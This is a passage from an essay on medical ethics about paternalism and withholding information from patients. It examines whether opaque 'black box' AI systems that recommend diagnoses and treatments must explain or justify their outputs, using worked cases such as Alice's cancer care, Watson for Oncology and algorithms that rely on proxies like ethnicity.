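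Now suppose the patient asks how lithium works, and the psychiatrist replies, "You don't need to worry about that." The refusal seems paternalistic, even though the question hasn't made the enzymes any more relevant to the choice of treatment. The psychiatrist no longer has to guess whether the patient wants to know. The patient may also take the refusal to mean that experts have settled the question, whereas he wasn't misled when the psychiatrist simply didn't bring it up. Whether enzymes are worth five minutes of his attention is for the patient to decide, and the psychiatrist has no special expertise on that. If the psychiatrist refuses because he thinks the patient would only brood about it, he substitutes his own judgement for the patient's. The doctor who lied to the widow about the drowning did something similar, though none of her decisions depended on the truth.

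The reason for the refusal still matters. If eleven people are waiting outside, the psychiatrist can say so and suggest asking a pharmacist, which is abrupt but not paternalistic. If he says "I don't know", he has answered the question. He should probably also ask why the man wants to know. The man may work in a bakery, sweat all day, and have heard that sweating is dangerous on lithium. It can be, so his question would concern a relevant fact even if it sounded like curiosity.

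The absence of a question proves much less when the patient doesn't know there is anything to ask about, as in Maree Whitaker's case. Patients can ask how a drug works because everyone knows it must work somehow, but a man who has never heard that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in his blood can't ask about that.

### The case for leaving things out

Irrelevant facts can also do harm by crowding out relevant ones. Suppose a woman can remember seven facts from an appointment, and three facts matter to her decision. If the doctor tells her seven facts, including those three, she remembers all three. If he lists forty, including those three, and she remembers seven at random, she remembers on average about half of one fact that matters (3 × 7/40).

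Real patients don't remember at random, and a sensible doctor puts the important facts first, so the effect needs testing. Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel tested it in *A Demonstration of "Less Can Be More" in Risk Graphics* (2010). They asked 832 women in an online survey to imagine having breast cancer and randomly showed them one of two kinds of chart. One gave the chances of four outcomes, including death from cancer and death from other causes, and the other showed only survival. Of the women with the simpler chart, 63% correctly gave the total chance of surviving with both chemotherapy and hormone therapy, compared with 50% of the others. The women with the simpler chart lost little information, because they could work out the overall chance of dying by subtraction.

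Shortening a whole consent form seems to help less. In a cluster-randomised trial that Grady, Touloumi and colleagues published in 2017, 154 clinics recruiting patients for an HIV study used either the standard consent form or a more concise one. The analysis included 4,229 participants. Among those given the concise form, 80.2% understood why the study assigned treatment by chance, compared with 82% of those given the standard form. Neither this difference nor the difference in total scores for understanding was significant.

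This counts against the idea that long forms overwhelm people. But participants who got the concise form were no worse off without the missing passages, so it is hard to see what good those passages did. Conversation may matter more than either form. Flory and Emanuel (2004) reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve research volunteers' understanding. Rewritten or redesigned forms significantly improved understanding in only 6 of 15 trials, and 5 of those 6 were of limited quality. Longer discussions with staff significantly improved it in 3 of 5 trials.

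The two findings about forms come from research volunteers, who may read more carefully than a patient in pain. Even so, the evidence supports removing details that distract a patient from a figure she needs and then discussing that figure with her, which is a narrower change than telling patients less.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

A doctor who wants to hide something can call it irrelevant. Lithium often causes a fine hand tremor. A psychiatrist who has seen what mania does to people may consider the tremor trivial and leave it out, along with the enzymes the drug acts on. But the tremor could end a watchmaker's career. The psychiatrist may not have thought of this, or he may suspect that the watchmaker would refuse the drug and so find it convenient to believe the tremor doesn't matter. Calling the tremor irrelevant can then be an excuse for withholding it, as sparing the patient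 was for the Chicago doctors who hid cancer diagnoses in 1961.

This is a serious objection to trusting the doctor's judgment, but the doctor still has to make one. The psychiatrist can better choose what to mention if he first asks the man what he does all day and what he would hate to lose. He can also imagine explaining an omission to the man later. He could easily say that he left out the enzymes because they wouldn't have affected the man's decision, but he would find it hard to say that he left out the tremor because the man might have refused.

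He should also offer to say more, and be specific about what. Instead of "Any questions?", he could say, "I've told you about the side effects that are common or dangerous. There's a longer list, and I can tell you what people think the drug does in the brain. Would you like either?" The patient then knows roughly what the psychiatrist has left out and can overrule his decision to omit it.

European medicine packets contain a leaflet with the longer list, so patients can read what the doctor left out, though a page of small print overloads them again. Clinics could ask people who have taken lithium for years what they wish they had heard at the start, and put that at the top of the page. Shy patients will still turn down offers of more information, so a doctor shouldn't rely on an offer for anything dangerous or anything he suspects the patient would care about.

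### From drugs to algorithms

Some AI systems now produce diagnoses and treatment recommendations that nobody can fully explain. To build a system that recognises skin cancer, for example, developers give it thousands of pictures labelled with the correct diagnosis. A training program adjusts the system's internal weights until its outputs match the labels, and the developers then test it on new pictures. They can count its mistakes, but they often can't explain how it gets from a picture to a diagnosis, which is why people call such a system a black box.

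In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine has always relied on treatments it can't explain. He holds that medicine knows little about what causes many diseases or how many treatments work, and that rigorous testing is often a better guide than the theories meant to explain the results. If doctors may prescribe lithium because trials show that it helps, they may use an algorithm because tests show that it is accurate. Kawamleh (2023), whom Prince and Savulescu cite for the same view, adds that human experts are black boxes too, since they can't fully explain how they reach a diagnosis, and that patients can still give them valid consent. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus, and they describe London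 as the figurehead of the side that values accuracy over explainability.

*The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument, because it holds AI to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. The history of breast cancer surgery supports the argument, because surgeons could give patients a clear explanation that turned out to be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, they removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, believing that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that women lived just as long after smaller operations.

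Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths. If an opaque system detects 95% of cancers and an explainable one detects 90%, the explainable system misses 50 more among 1,000 people with cancer.

But the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug that works in one hospital will probably work in the next, whereas an algorithm may not. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, it couldn't grade many images because the lighting was poor.

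Another critic in their review calls the comparison with lithium "inapt" because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient he considered. He can be cautious about prescribing it to a woman if the trials included hardly anyone of her age or ethnicity. When the recommendation comes from an opaque system, he doesn't know which facts it used. Blackman and Veerapen reply that he can still compare the patient with the people in the system's training data. This is a good reply if the developers publish that data. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the model behind DermAssist, Google's app for skin conditions, came from people with the darkest type of skin. Someone with very dark skin could learn from that figure to be wary of the app without knowing how it reaches its conclusions.

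The critic is right, though, that a psychiatrist can say why he chose lithium even if he can't explain how it works in the body: "You've had two manic episodes, and lithium makes a third less likely." With a black box, it may be unclear why the system chose this treatment for this patient. The comparison with lithium therefore works better for a system that reads scans than for one that chooses between treatments, because a patient whose scan is being read mostly needs to know the system's record with similar patients.

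Some algorithms are also opaque for reasons that don't apply to lithium. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) repeats Burrell's three reasons a system can be opaque: a company keeps it secret, its users lack the training to understand it, or its machine learning is too complex for anyone to follow. Only the last kind of opacity is like that of a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. A company that knows what its system relies on and refuses to say is withholding information, usually for its own benefit.

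### Reliability and what to do about it

Durán and Jongsma defend belief in black boxes with a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors can judge its reliability by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking whether the results are artefacts of the model, looking at its record of successes and failures, and asking experts.

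They don't think a second program that explains the first would solve the problem, because doctors would then need a reason to trust the second program. (They later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.)

A system that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it, and that 1 person in 100 has the disease. Among 10,000 people, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 who aren't. Only 95 of the 590 people it flags, or 16%, have the disease. A patient with a positive result should ask how often positive results are right.

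Durán and Jongsma themselves insist that even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues agree in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), that a black box could justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer without justifying him in giving her chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

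Suppose the system reliably puts the baby's risk of infection at 20%. If delaying antibiotics for an infected baby is ten times as bad as giving a healthy one a needless course, the doctor should treat at once whenever the risk is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, as it is here. If delay is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25% and he should wait. The parents may have their own view of how to weigh these harms, and a more accurate system wouldn't settle that question. If the doctor tells them only that the computer recommends antibiotics, he leaves out the part of the decision they could have judged for themselves.

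Holm (2023) argues that to justify using a system's output in medical decisions, clinicians need access to an explanation of why the system produced it, as well as validation that the system is safe and reliable. He calls this the Explanation View. It would rule out many accurate systems, though how many depends on what counts as an explanation and who has to be able to give it.

### An explanation from someone

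Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) gave a less demanding answer. As Prince and Savulescu report it, they accept that patients generally don't care about the technical details of medical machines, but think it matters that somebody could explain them. A developer can explain how a new scanner works if the doctor can't, but nobody can explain a black box. On this view, a doctor who offers to tell a patient more can rely on what other people know, including the engineers.

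Read strictly, the requirement would exclude lithium, since no researcher can yet explain how it steadies mood. The requirement is more plausible if it means that someone must be able to answer the questions a patient has reason to ask, such as which patients the developers tested the system on, how often it is wrong for people like her, and what it is designed to achieve. Prince and Savulescu suggest that a professional other than the doctor could learn a system's accuracy, training data and limits. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. A developer may want to know which pixels activated the system, while a patient wants to know whether the treatment will make her sick.

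Prince and Savulescu oppose blanket bans on black boxes in healthcare. They argue that a system must be at least as accurate as doctors, but that accuracy alone isn't enough to justify its use. In one of their cases, a woman has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box recommends a treatment that has substantially reduced pain in 70% of patients, but the system gives no explanation of why the medication works. Her doctor prefers a treatment that has a 50% chance of success and comes with an explanation. He tells her about both and lets her choose.

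If she cares only about relief, she should choose the first treatment. To choose the second, she would have to value the explanation as much as a 20-point better chance of relief. Someone who has been disbelieved for ten years might, though an explained treatment can still fail half the time. The doctor isn't withholding anything when he can't explain how the first treatment works. But he can't decide for her how much an explanation matters, so he should tell her that this treatment comes without one.

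Prince and Savulescu think explanations matter more when a decision involves fairness. A patient who doesn't get a liver transplant will want to know whether the system ranked her below others for a good reason, and she can't learn that from its accuracy at predicting who will survive. But in remote areas with few doctors, they would let patients use a tested system without a doctor present, provided that a human reviews its decisions on request.

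Such a review is worth having, but the patient has to know she can ask for it. And if the system is a black box, the reviewing doctor can't see why it recommended the treatment. He can tell her whether he would recommend it too, and give his own reasons, which may differ from the system's.

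## Alice and the cancer recommendation that came without reasons

A doctor may decide to follow a system's treatment recommendation without being able to see the reasons for it. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine a doctor who does this when treating a dying woman.

Alice has advanced cancer and only months to live, and she hopes to see her granddaughter born in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, enters her details into an algorithm, which recommends palliative care to keep her comfortable rather than chemotherapy. Bob tells her he can't say why the algorithm recommends this. His own judgement favours chemotherapy, but studies have found that the algorithm's recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement, so he recommends palliative care.

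Bob is open with Alice. He can't withhold the algorithm's reasons, because he doesn't know them, and he even tells her that he would have chosen differently. Muralidharan and colleagues still think he risks treating her paternalistically.

### What the algorithm maximises

Bob's algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one, so two years at half quality count the same as one year in full health.

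Suppose, to use invented figures, that Alice would live for four months on average with palliative care, at 70% of full quality. That is worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 months in full health. Chemotherapy would give her seven months at 35%, worth 7 × 0.35 = 2.45 healthy months, so palliative care is better by this measure. But chemotherapy would also raise her chance of living to see the birth from 10% to 60%. She would lose 0.35 healthy months and gain 50 percentage points in her chance of being there, so she should choose chemotherapy if being at the birth is worth more to her than 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7 healthy months, or about three weeks, which it surely is.

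Muralidharan and colleagues point out that it isn't safe for Bob to ignore the algorithm whenever a patient cares about something other than QALYs, either. Palliative care may offer the most QALYs because chemotherapy would make Alice severely ill for a long time, or because even chemotherapy wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. In either case, she might prefer palliative care herself.

| What chemotherapy would do for Alice | Worth in healthy months | Chance of seeing the birth | Chemotherapy is better for her if the birth is worth more than |
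|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months at 35% quality | 2.45 | 60% | 0.7 healthy months |
| Seven months at 10% quality | 0.7 | 60% | 4.2 healthy months |
| Four and a half months at 50% quality | 2.25 | 15% | 11 healthy months |

The algorithm should recommend palliative care in all three situations, since it is worth 2.8 healthy months in each. Alice should refuse it in the first but probably accept it in the last, unless she values being at the birth about four times as much as everything else she has left. Bob doesn't know which situation she is in. The algorithm may not calculate QALYs. Its developers trained it on past cases labelled with the correct treatment, and they know only that its answers usually maximise QALYs.

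In practice, Alice might not have to choose between the two kinds of care. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, recommends that developers support early palliative care alongside treatment of the disease. It also recommends basing a tool's target on the patient's goals rather than using survival or cost as a proxy for them.

### The charge of machine paternalism

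Muralidharan and colleagues think a treatment should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to understand why it does. To support the first requirement, they describe Hal and Sal, who both have cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each another six months, with a lot of suffering. Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months, while Hal has settled his affairs and has no such event to wait for. Chemotherapy would plausibly benefit Sal and harm Hal, even though their medical situations are the same.

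The second requirement is more controversial. If a doctor picks the treatment that suits Alice without discussing it with her, he still makes himself the person who decides what happens to her body. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that giving her good evidence that the treatment suits her wouldn't fix this. They imagine a doctor who tells his patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and says which option is best for her. He is right about what she cares about, and she has every reason to believe him. They still find him objectionably authoritarian, because he doesn't connect the treatment to her values in a way that she could think through for herself.

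The example is persuasive, but it may prove less than it is meant to. Suppose the doctor adds that he would be happy to explain, and the patient says there's no need. She understands no more than before about why the treatment suits her, yet he no longer seems authoritarian, because she has chosen to rely on him. A patient may decline an explanation just as she may decline to hear a diagnosis. So the doctor probably owes her the chance to hear his reasons, whether or not she takes it. Bob can't offer Alice that chance, because the only reasons he has are his own, and they favour chemotherapy.

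Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that Bob acts paternalistically if he follows or rejects the algorithm by reflex. They argue that if he follows it, he lets a goal that Alice didn't choose determine her care, and if he rejects it, he decides for her that a recommendation she might have found useful is worthless. The charge seems weaker when he rejects it. A doctor who has no such algorithm isn't paternalistic for relying on his own judgement, and if Bob discusses the birth with Alice and they choose chemotherapy together, it is hard to see how he has bypassed her.

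Bob could also present both options and let Alice choose. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu considered this solution in an earlier blog post, *Three Observations about Justifying AI*. They objected that some patients are unconscious, that a doctor deciding which of two patients to treat can't leave the decision to them, and that patients are poorly placed to judge a new technology. Only the last objection applies to Alice. Bob wouldn't be acting paternalistically, since the choice would be hers, but she would have to choose without knowing whether chemotherapy could keep her alive until the birth.

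### Whether a machine can be paternalistic

The term "machine paternalism" suggests that the algorithm itself treats Alice paternalistically. According to *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, many publications mention the idea but few analyse it in depth. The article quotes a definition of machine paternalism as independent decision-making by AI with little or no participation by the patient. This definition is too broad, because it would include a pacemaker that used AI to time its pulses. The pacemaker would make thousands of decisions a day without consulting the patient, but nobody would call it paternalistic.

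On the usual definitions, a paternalist has beliefs about the other person or her good. Shiffrin's definition doesn't require a kind motive, but the paternalist must still think that his judgement is better than hers in some respect. Bob's algorithm finds patterns that link symptoms to treatments. It has no beliefs about Alice's judgement, so it can't be paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense.

The people who build the algorithm can be paternalistic. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI threatens to bring paternalism back because it relies on the values of those who program it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* similarly argues that experts who choose the norms a robot will enforce may be deciding what other people ought to do for their own good. Developers would fit Shiffrin's definition of paternalism well if they chose QALYs to correct what they saw as dying patients' tendency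 to cling to life for too long, but not if they chose QALYs because they had the data.

Bob is a harder case. He believes that the algorithm predicts results better than he does, which isn't a belief about Alice. If he also trusts it over her on whether a birth is worth some months of nausea, he is substituting its recommendation for her judgement. If he never considered that question, he is careless rather than paternalistic. Either way, Alice may get a treatment that reflects someone else's priorities, even if nobody involved thinks she is a poor judge of her own life.

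### Watson for Oncology

An earlier dispute about hidden values concerned a real product, IBM's Watson for Oncology. It took a patient's details from her medical record and sorted the possible treatments into three groups: green for recommended, amber for worth considering, and red for not recommended. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. It ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time patients live without signs of the cancer.

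The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall criticised this ranking in *Computer knows best?* (2019). The system applied the same goal to every patient, although some would trade time for comfort. It also didn't show that it was making a value judgement, so doctors and patients could mistake the top of the list for the medically correct answer. She feared a return to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role. (Disease-free survival isn't the same as length of life either, so the ranking could mislead even a patient who only wanted to live as long as possible.)

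McDougall proposed "value-flexible" systems, which would use each patient's values to rank treatments. She thought such systems could improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors and patients to talk about what they were trying to achieve.

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, raised three objections. He argued that McDougall confused AI with machine learning, which made Watson sound more threatening than it was. He also thought she underestimated how well machine learning could personalise medicine, since a system with enough data could account for patients' differing values better than an overworked cancer specialist. Finally, he accused her of confusing advice with decisions. Watson gave evidence-based advice to the doctor, but the doctor and patient still made the decision.

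The first objection is weak, because a ranking can hide a value judgement whatever we call the program that produces it. The second describes possible future systems that are close to McDougall's own proposal. McDougall (2019) insisted in her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, that such systems bring both risks and opportunities.

Di Nucci's third objection is the best. He argues that respect for autonomy requires doctors to involve patients in decisions, but not in producing the evidence. He also points out that doctors ranked options for their patients long before computers did. But ranking one treatment first already involves weighing survival against comfort, which is part of the decision. A doctor can easily turn such advice into a decision, as Bob does when he follows it against his own judgement.

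Di Nucci ended by worrying that McDougall's remedy, including the patient's values in the system's calculations, might make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A doctor who saw surgery ranked first couldn't tell whether the ranking came from the evidence or the patient's answers. This worry is in tension with his claim that machine learning is well placed to handle patients' values, but it is a good reason to keep medical predictions separate from judgements about what matters.

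In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) suggested measuring Watson's effect on autonomy in a way that researchers can also assess patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options and help patients think about what they want. The measure is value-congruence, meaning how well patients' choices match their values. Researchers could ask patients how much they care about living longer and about staying comfortable, then check whether patients whose doctors use Watson choose matching treatments more often than other patients do.

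This would usefully test whether treatments fit patients' values, but it wouldn't show whether patients can see that they fit. The doctor who has known his patient for thirty years would get a perfect score even if the patient couldn't see that the treatment fit.

Watson didn't last long enough for the argument to be settled. According to TechTarget, a major hospital ended its collaboration on the cancer system, and other hospitals left in later years. Ridley (2022), in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, wrote that IBM had agreed to sell its health data business to Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The deal left out IBM's core Watson technology and closed that June. Becker's Hospital Review's *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data assets* doesn't mention Watson for Oncology among the product lines of the new company,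 Merative.

In InformationWeek's *Watson Health Sale Signals More Pragmatic AI for Healthcare*, an analyst at the research firm Gartner blamed Watson's commercial failure on marketing that had got ahead of the research and engineering. That has nothing to do with hidden values, so the failure doesn't show that McDougall was right.

### Missing medical reasons

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch think the problem is that the doctor and patient can't recover the medical reasoning behind the recommendation. They think the two can deal with a clash of values by talking about it and looking for another treatment.

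The argument assumes that AI systems will eventually be more accurate and better informed than any doctor. A doctor should then normally follow them, as a general practitioner should normally follow a specialist's reading of a scan. But a doctor should also share information and reason with patients so that they can make an informed decision. If nobody can explain why the system recommends a treatment, the doctor can't do both.

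In one example, a system predicts that Mary has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. She asks her doctor why her risk is so high, and he can say only that the system is very accurate. In a second version, the system ranks treatments by their chance of success and puts removing both breasts first. Mary would much prefer hormone treatment, which has a low predicted chance of success. Her doctor can tell her the chances of success and the side effects, but not why hormone treatment would probably fail for her.

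Mary mostly needs the chances and side effects, but an explanation would also be of some use to her. The low chance for hormone treatment might depend on an error in her records, or on something she could change. A patient may be able to correct a doctor who explains his advice, but Mary's doctor can't explain his.

Bjerring and Busch deny that this is like prescribing a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. A doctor can usually say who took part in the drug's trials and how they did. An AI system may rely on hundreds of variables, perhaps including education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, and even a complete list of them might make no sense to anyone. This is a real difference, but Mary's doctor could still check the system's record with similar patients.

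### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Mary wants to know why the system reached its recommendation, whereas Alice mainly needs to know whether there are good reasons to accept the recommendation she was given. An explanatory reason is whatever led a person or system to a recommendation. A justifying reason makes the recommendation right for the patient, whether or not that reason helped produce it.

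Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference between explaining and justifying an action with John, who suspects he has a blood-borne infection. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. That explains his action but doesn't justify it, because he puts other people at risk. Similarly, an appeal court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to find out what actually motivated her. Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than an explanation. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, likewise suggests that regulators could judge AI tools by their justifiability when nobody can explain them.

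Muralidharan and colleagues return to Hal to show that even an accurate explanation can do harm. An algorithm recommends palliative care for him largely because he plays badminton, which happened to be associated with palliative care in its training data. Hal learns this from LIME, a program that uses a simple equation to approximate how a black box behaves in cases close to his. He may well reject the recommendation as silly and choose chemotherapy. But he loves food, and chemotherapy would bring nausea, mouth sores and a poor appetite, so palliative care would have suited him better.

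It was still useful to him, because an algorithm that relies on badminton is a poor guide to his treatment. He should look for other reasons before he accepts its advice, and if he finds them, he no longer needs the algorithm.

Patients may also care about the real reason because they suspect a conflict of interest. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that disputes over withdrawing treatment often arise when doctors haven't made clear whether their main reason is that the treatment won't work or that resources are scarce. Alice could fairly ask the same about her recommendation, since health services use QALYs to decide which treatments to pay for. She couldn't learn from a list of good reasons for palliative care whether someone had built the system to save money.

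### How Justifiable AI would work

Muralidharan and colleagues propose a hypothetical "Justifiable AI" made of two systems. The primary system makes the recommendation and may be a black box. The secondary system generates reasons that would support the recommendation and lists the values a patient would need to hold to find them persuasive.

They base the idea on software that identifies birds. One program classifies a picture as a western grebe, and a secondary system explains that the bird has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and red eyes. Those features distinguish a western grebe, but the first program may have used different ones. In medicine, the secondary system would use the patient's symptoms and history, and what doctors know about each treatment.

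With such a system, Alice's appointment would go like this:

1. The primary system recommends palliative care. It doesn't know about her granddaughter.
2. The secondary system, a language model, looks for reasons that would justify the recommendation. It finds one: chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality.
3. Bob checks that this fits the facts of her case and current medical knowledge.
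4. Alice compares the reason with her own priorities. She tells Bob that six months is what she wants, and that she will put up with moderate discomfort to be at the birth.
5. They agree that the reason doesn't apply to her. They set the recommendation aside, and she chooses chemotherapy.

This has a clear advantage over a value-flexible system, because Alice only has to respond to the reason she is given, while the system would have to know about the birth in advance. No form could ask about every event a patient might want to live for, and Alice's answers could change overnight if her daughter found out she was pregnant.

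The secondary system might also help doctors catch mistakes. In their earlier post, Muralidharan and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommended milder treatment for pneumonia patients with asthma because it rated them as less likely to die. These patients did die less often, but only because doctors gave them the more aggressive treatment they needed. If the secondary system could give only a nonsensical reason for the recommendation, that would alert the doctor. But a fluent system might give a plausible reason, so a plausible justification is weaker evidence for a recommendation than a nonsensical one is against it.

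Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justifications at all, because facts about the world can't settle which values to adopt. The objection is less serious for Alice, since the secondary system leaves it to her to say what she values, though the system's wording could still influence her. The sample justification that Muralidharan and colleagues write for Hal says that few people would tolerate the side effects "for only a six-month extension of life", and both "few people" and "only" push him towards palliative care.

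The facts in the justification are a bigger problem. Alice chooses chemotherapy because the secondary system says it would give her six more months. But that system composes its reasons without knowing what drove the recommendation. The primary system may have picked up signs that chemotherapy would give her only two more weeks, as in the last row of the table. She would then go through the treatment and probably miss the birth anyway. Bob is supposed to catch such errors, but the main reason for consulting the algorithm is that it may be more accurate than he is. A justification can appeal to any value that Alice shares, even if the algorithm never considered it, but she can't safely substitute a plausible prediction for the best one available. (Composed reasons could also mislead her about how the system works, which matters more when its real grounds are something like a patient's ethnicity.)

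Developers could avoid much of this by training a system to predict how long Alice would live with each treatment, how ill she would feel, and how likely she is to see the birth. They could test the predictions against what happened to earlier patients, even if nobody understood how the system made them. Alice could then weigh the chance of seeing the birth against the discomfort herself.

Muralidharan and colleagues consider restricting AI to medical facts in this way, but reply that doctors already use Watson for value-laden recommendations and are unlikely to stop. By 2024, hospitals had been dropping Watson for years, and a practice isn't good just because it is common. They also reply that somebody should still be able to understand why a medical prediction is sound. That is reasonable, but that person needn't be Alice. If Bob could tell her that chemotherapy would give her a 60% chance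 of seeing her granddaughter, and that such predictions had proved accurate for patients like her, she would have most of what she needs to decide.

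## Dave and the algorithm that used his ethnicity

Alice could decide well without knowing how an algorithm made its predictions, as long as they were accurate for patients like her. But when a doctor can see what an algorithm relied on, she has to decide whether to tell the patient.

Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might shrink the tumour and give him a few more years, but they would probably also cause nausea, poor appetite, and mouth blisters and ulcers. Food matters a great deal in his community, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy the meals he shares with it. Palliative care would suit him better, though he hasn't worked this out for himself. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy, because most people would accept a sore mouth in exchange for extra years. The AI system she consults recommends palliative care,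 partly because of Dave's ethnic group.

Two of the three philosophers who invented Hal, the badminton player, later added Dave's case. They imagine that ethnicity correlates with things that do matter to the decision, such as how people feel about food and how badly they suffer from side effects.

We can doubt that palliative care is best for Dave, since mouth sores usually heal once chemotherapy ends, and a man who could gain years of life might feel differently about food after a month. But if it is best for him, and Susan hides the role of his ethnicity because she fears that knowing it would upset him and put him off the right treatment, is she treating him paternalistically?

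### The argument from irrelevance

Muralidharan and colleagues answer this near the end of their paper about Hal. They accept that it can be objectionably paternalistic to withhold information that is relevant to a decision. But they say it isn't paternalistic to withhold irrelevant information that is "potentially distracting and alienating". This is the usual explanation of the tumour and the scanner physics, applied to the inside of an algorithm. The full argument would go like this:

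1. Withholding a fact from a patient for his own good is paternalistic only if the fact is relevant to his decision.
2. An AI system's internal grounds (the inputs, weights and steps that in fact produced its output) are mostly proxies, meaning variables that merely correlate with what matters.
3. Knowing which proxies a system used doesn't show a patient whether the recommended treatment suits him.
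4. So internal grounds are mostly irrelevant to his decision.
5. So keeping them from him is mostly not paternalistic.

Muralidharan and colleagues assert the link between relevance and paternalism without arguing for it. They use Hal's case to argue that the grounds don't show whether a treatment suits the patient. The general claim about proxies is only implicit in their paper, but the philosophers who invented Dave's case later state it explicitly. Neither paper states the two conclusions in this general form, so they are inferences from what these philosophers say.

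The argument overlooks that a fact can be relevant to whether a patient should accept a treatment even if it doesn't justify the treatment. David Golde's plans for John Moore's cells didn't show whether Moore should travel to Los Angeles, but they affected how much he should trust Golde's advice to go. Similarly, Hal can learn something about his adviser from the badminton, even though it is irrelevant to chemotherapy.

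The grounds therefore become more relevant the more the patient relies on the system. If Dave talks to Susan and realises he would hate to lose his meals, he has his own reason for choosing palliative care, and nothing about the algorithm should change his mind. If he accepts the recommendation only because the system is usually right, its grounds could matter a great deal.

Suppose 100 people in Dave's ethnic group have his kind of cancer, and the system recommends palliative care to all of them. It is right for the 80 who feel about food as he does and wrong for the other 20. One of the 20 is Dan, who eats a sandwich at his desk most days and would gladly live on soup for a year to gain two more. If Dan knows only that the system is right four times in five, he should probably follow it. If Susan tells him that it relied on his ethnicity, probably as a proxy for a love of food, he can see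 that the recommendation doesn't fit him.

Unlike the system, Dan can check what the proxy stands for. So proxies can help show whether a treatment suits a patient, at least when somebody knows what they stand for.

A defender of the argument could reply that Susan needn't mention ethnicity, because she could say that palliative care suits people who would hate to lose their enjoyment of food, and Dan would say that he isn't one of them. This works if she thinks to mention food. But if she doesn't know the system's reasons, she might say that palliative care means fewer days in hospital. Dan might choose palliative care for that reason and die two years early.

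### Grounds that reveal a mistake

Some proxies are bad for everyone they apply to. The computer scientist Rich Caruana has written about the best-known example in medicine, a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk.

For example, suppose that 10 out of every 100 ordinary pneumonia patients die. Out of every 100 who also have asthma, 15 would die with ordinary care, but the hospital sends them to intensive care and only 5 do. A model trained on the hospital's records associates asthma with half the risk of death. If the hospital then uses the model to choose who can go home, the death rate among patients with asthma could rise from 5% to 15%.

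Developers wouldn't catch this by testing the model on more of the hospital's records, because patients with asthma really do die less often there. The model's good track record hides the problem here, though a track record can often stand in for an explanation. But a patient who hears that she can go home partly because she has asthma will probably ask someone to check. She still won't know which treatment she needs, but she'll know that the recommendation is a poor reason to go home, and that could save her life.

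Hal has more trouble with badminton, because he can't tell whether it is a reasonable stand-in for something that affects his quality of life or a flaw in the training data. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have overrated the importance of playing one's favourite sport.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, are more hopeful, although Schaefer and Savulescu also co-wrote the paper about Hal. They suggest badminton may stand for an active lifestyle. Hal's doctor could use it to start a conversation about how he lives, which might bring out preferences neither of them had noticed. Their suggestion is a little optimistic, since one might expect a fit man to tolerate chemotherapy better than most. But asking about a strange ground is sensible. If four in five strange grounds turn out to be harmless, a patient who rejects every recommendation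 that has one will usually be making a mistake, and asking takes only a few minutes.

Patients can also spot errors that their doctors would miss. Ploug and Holm describe a patient who learns that a test result was important for her diagnosis, but knows she never had the test. Her doctor may see nothing wrong, because the result is in her record. This is one of the best reasons to tell patients at least the main facts about them that a system used.

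### Unfair grounds

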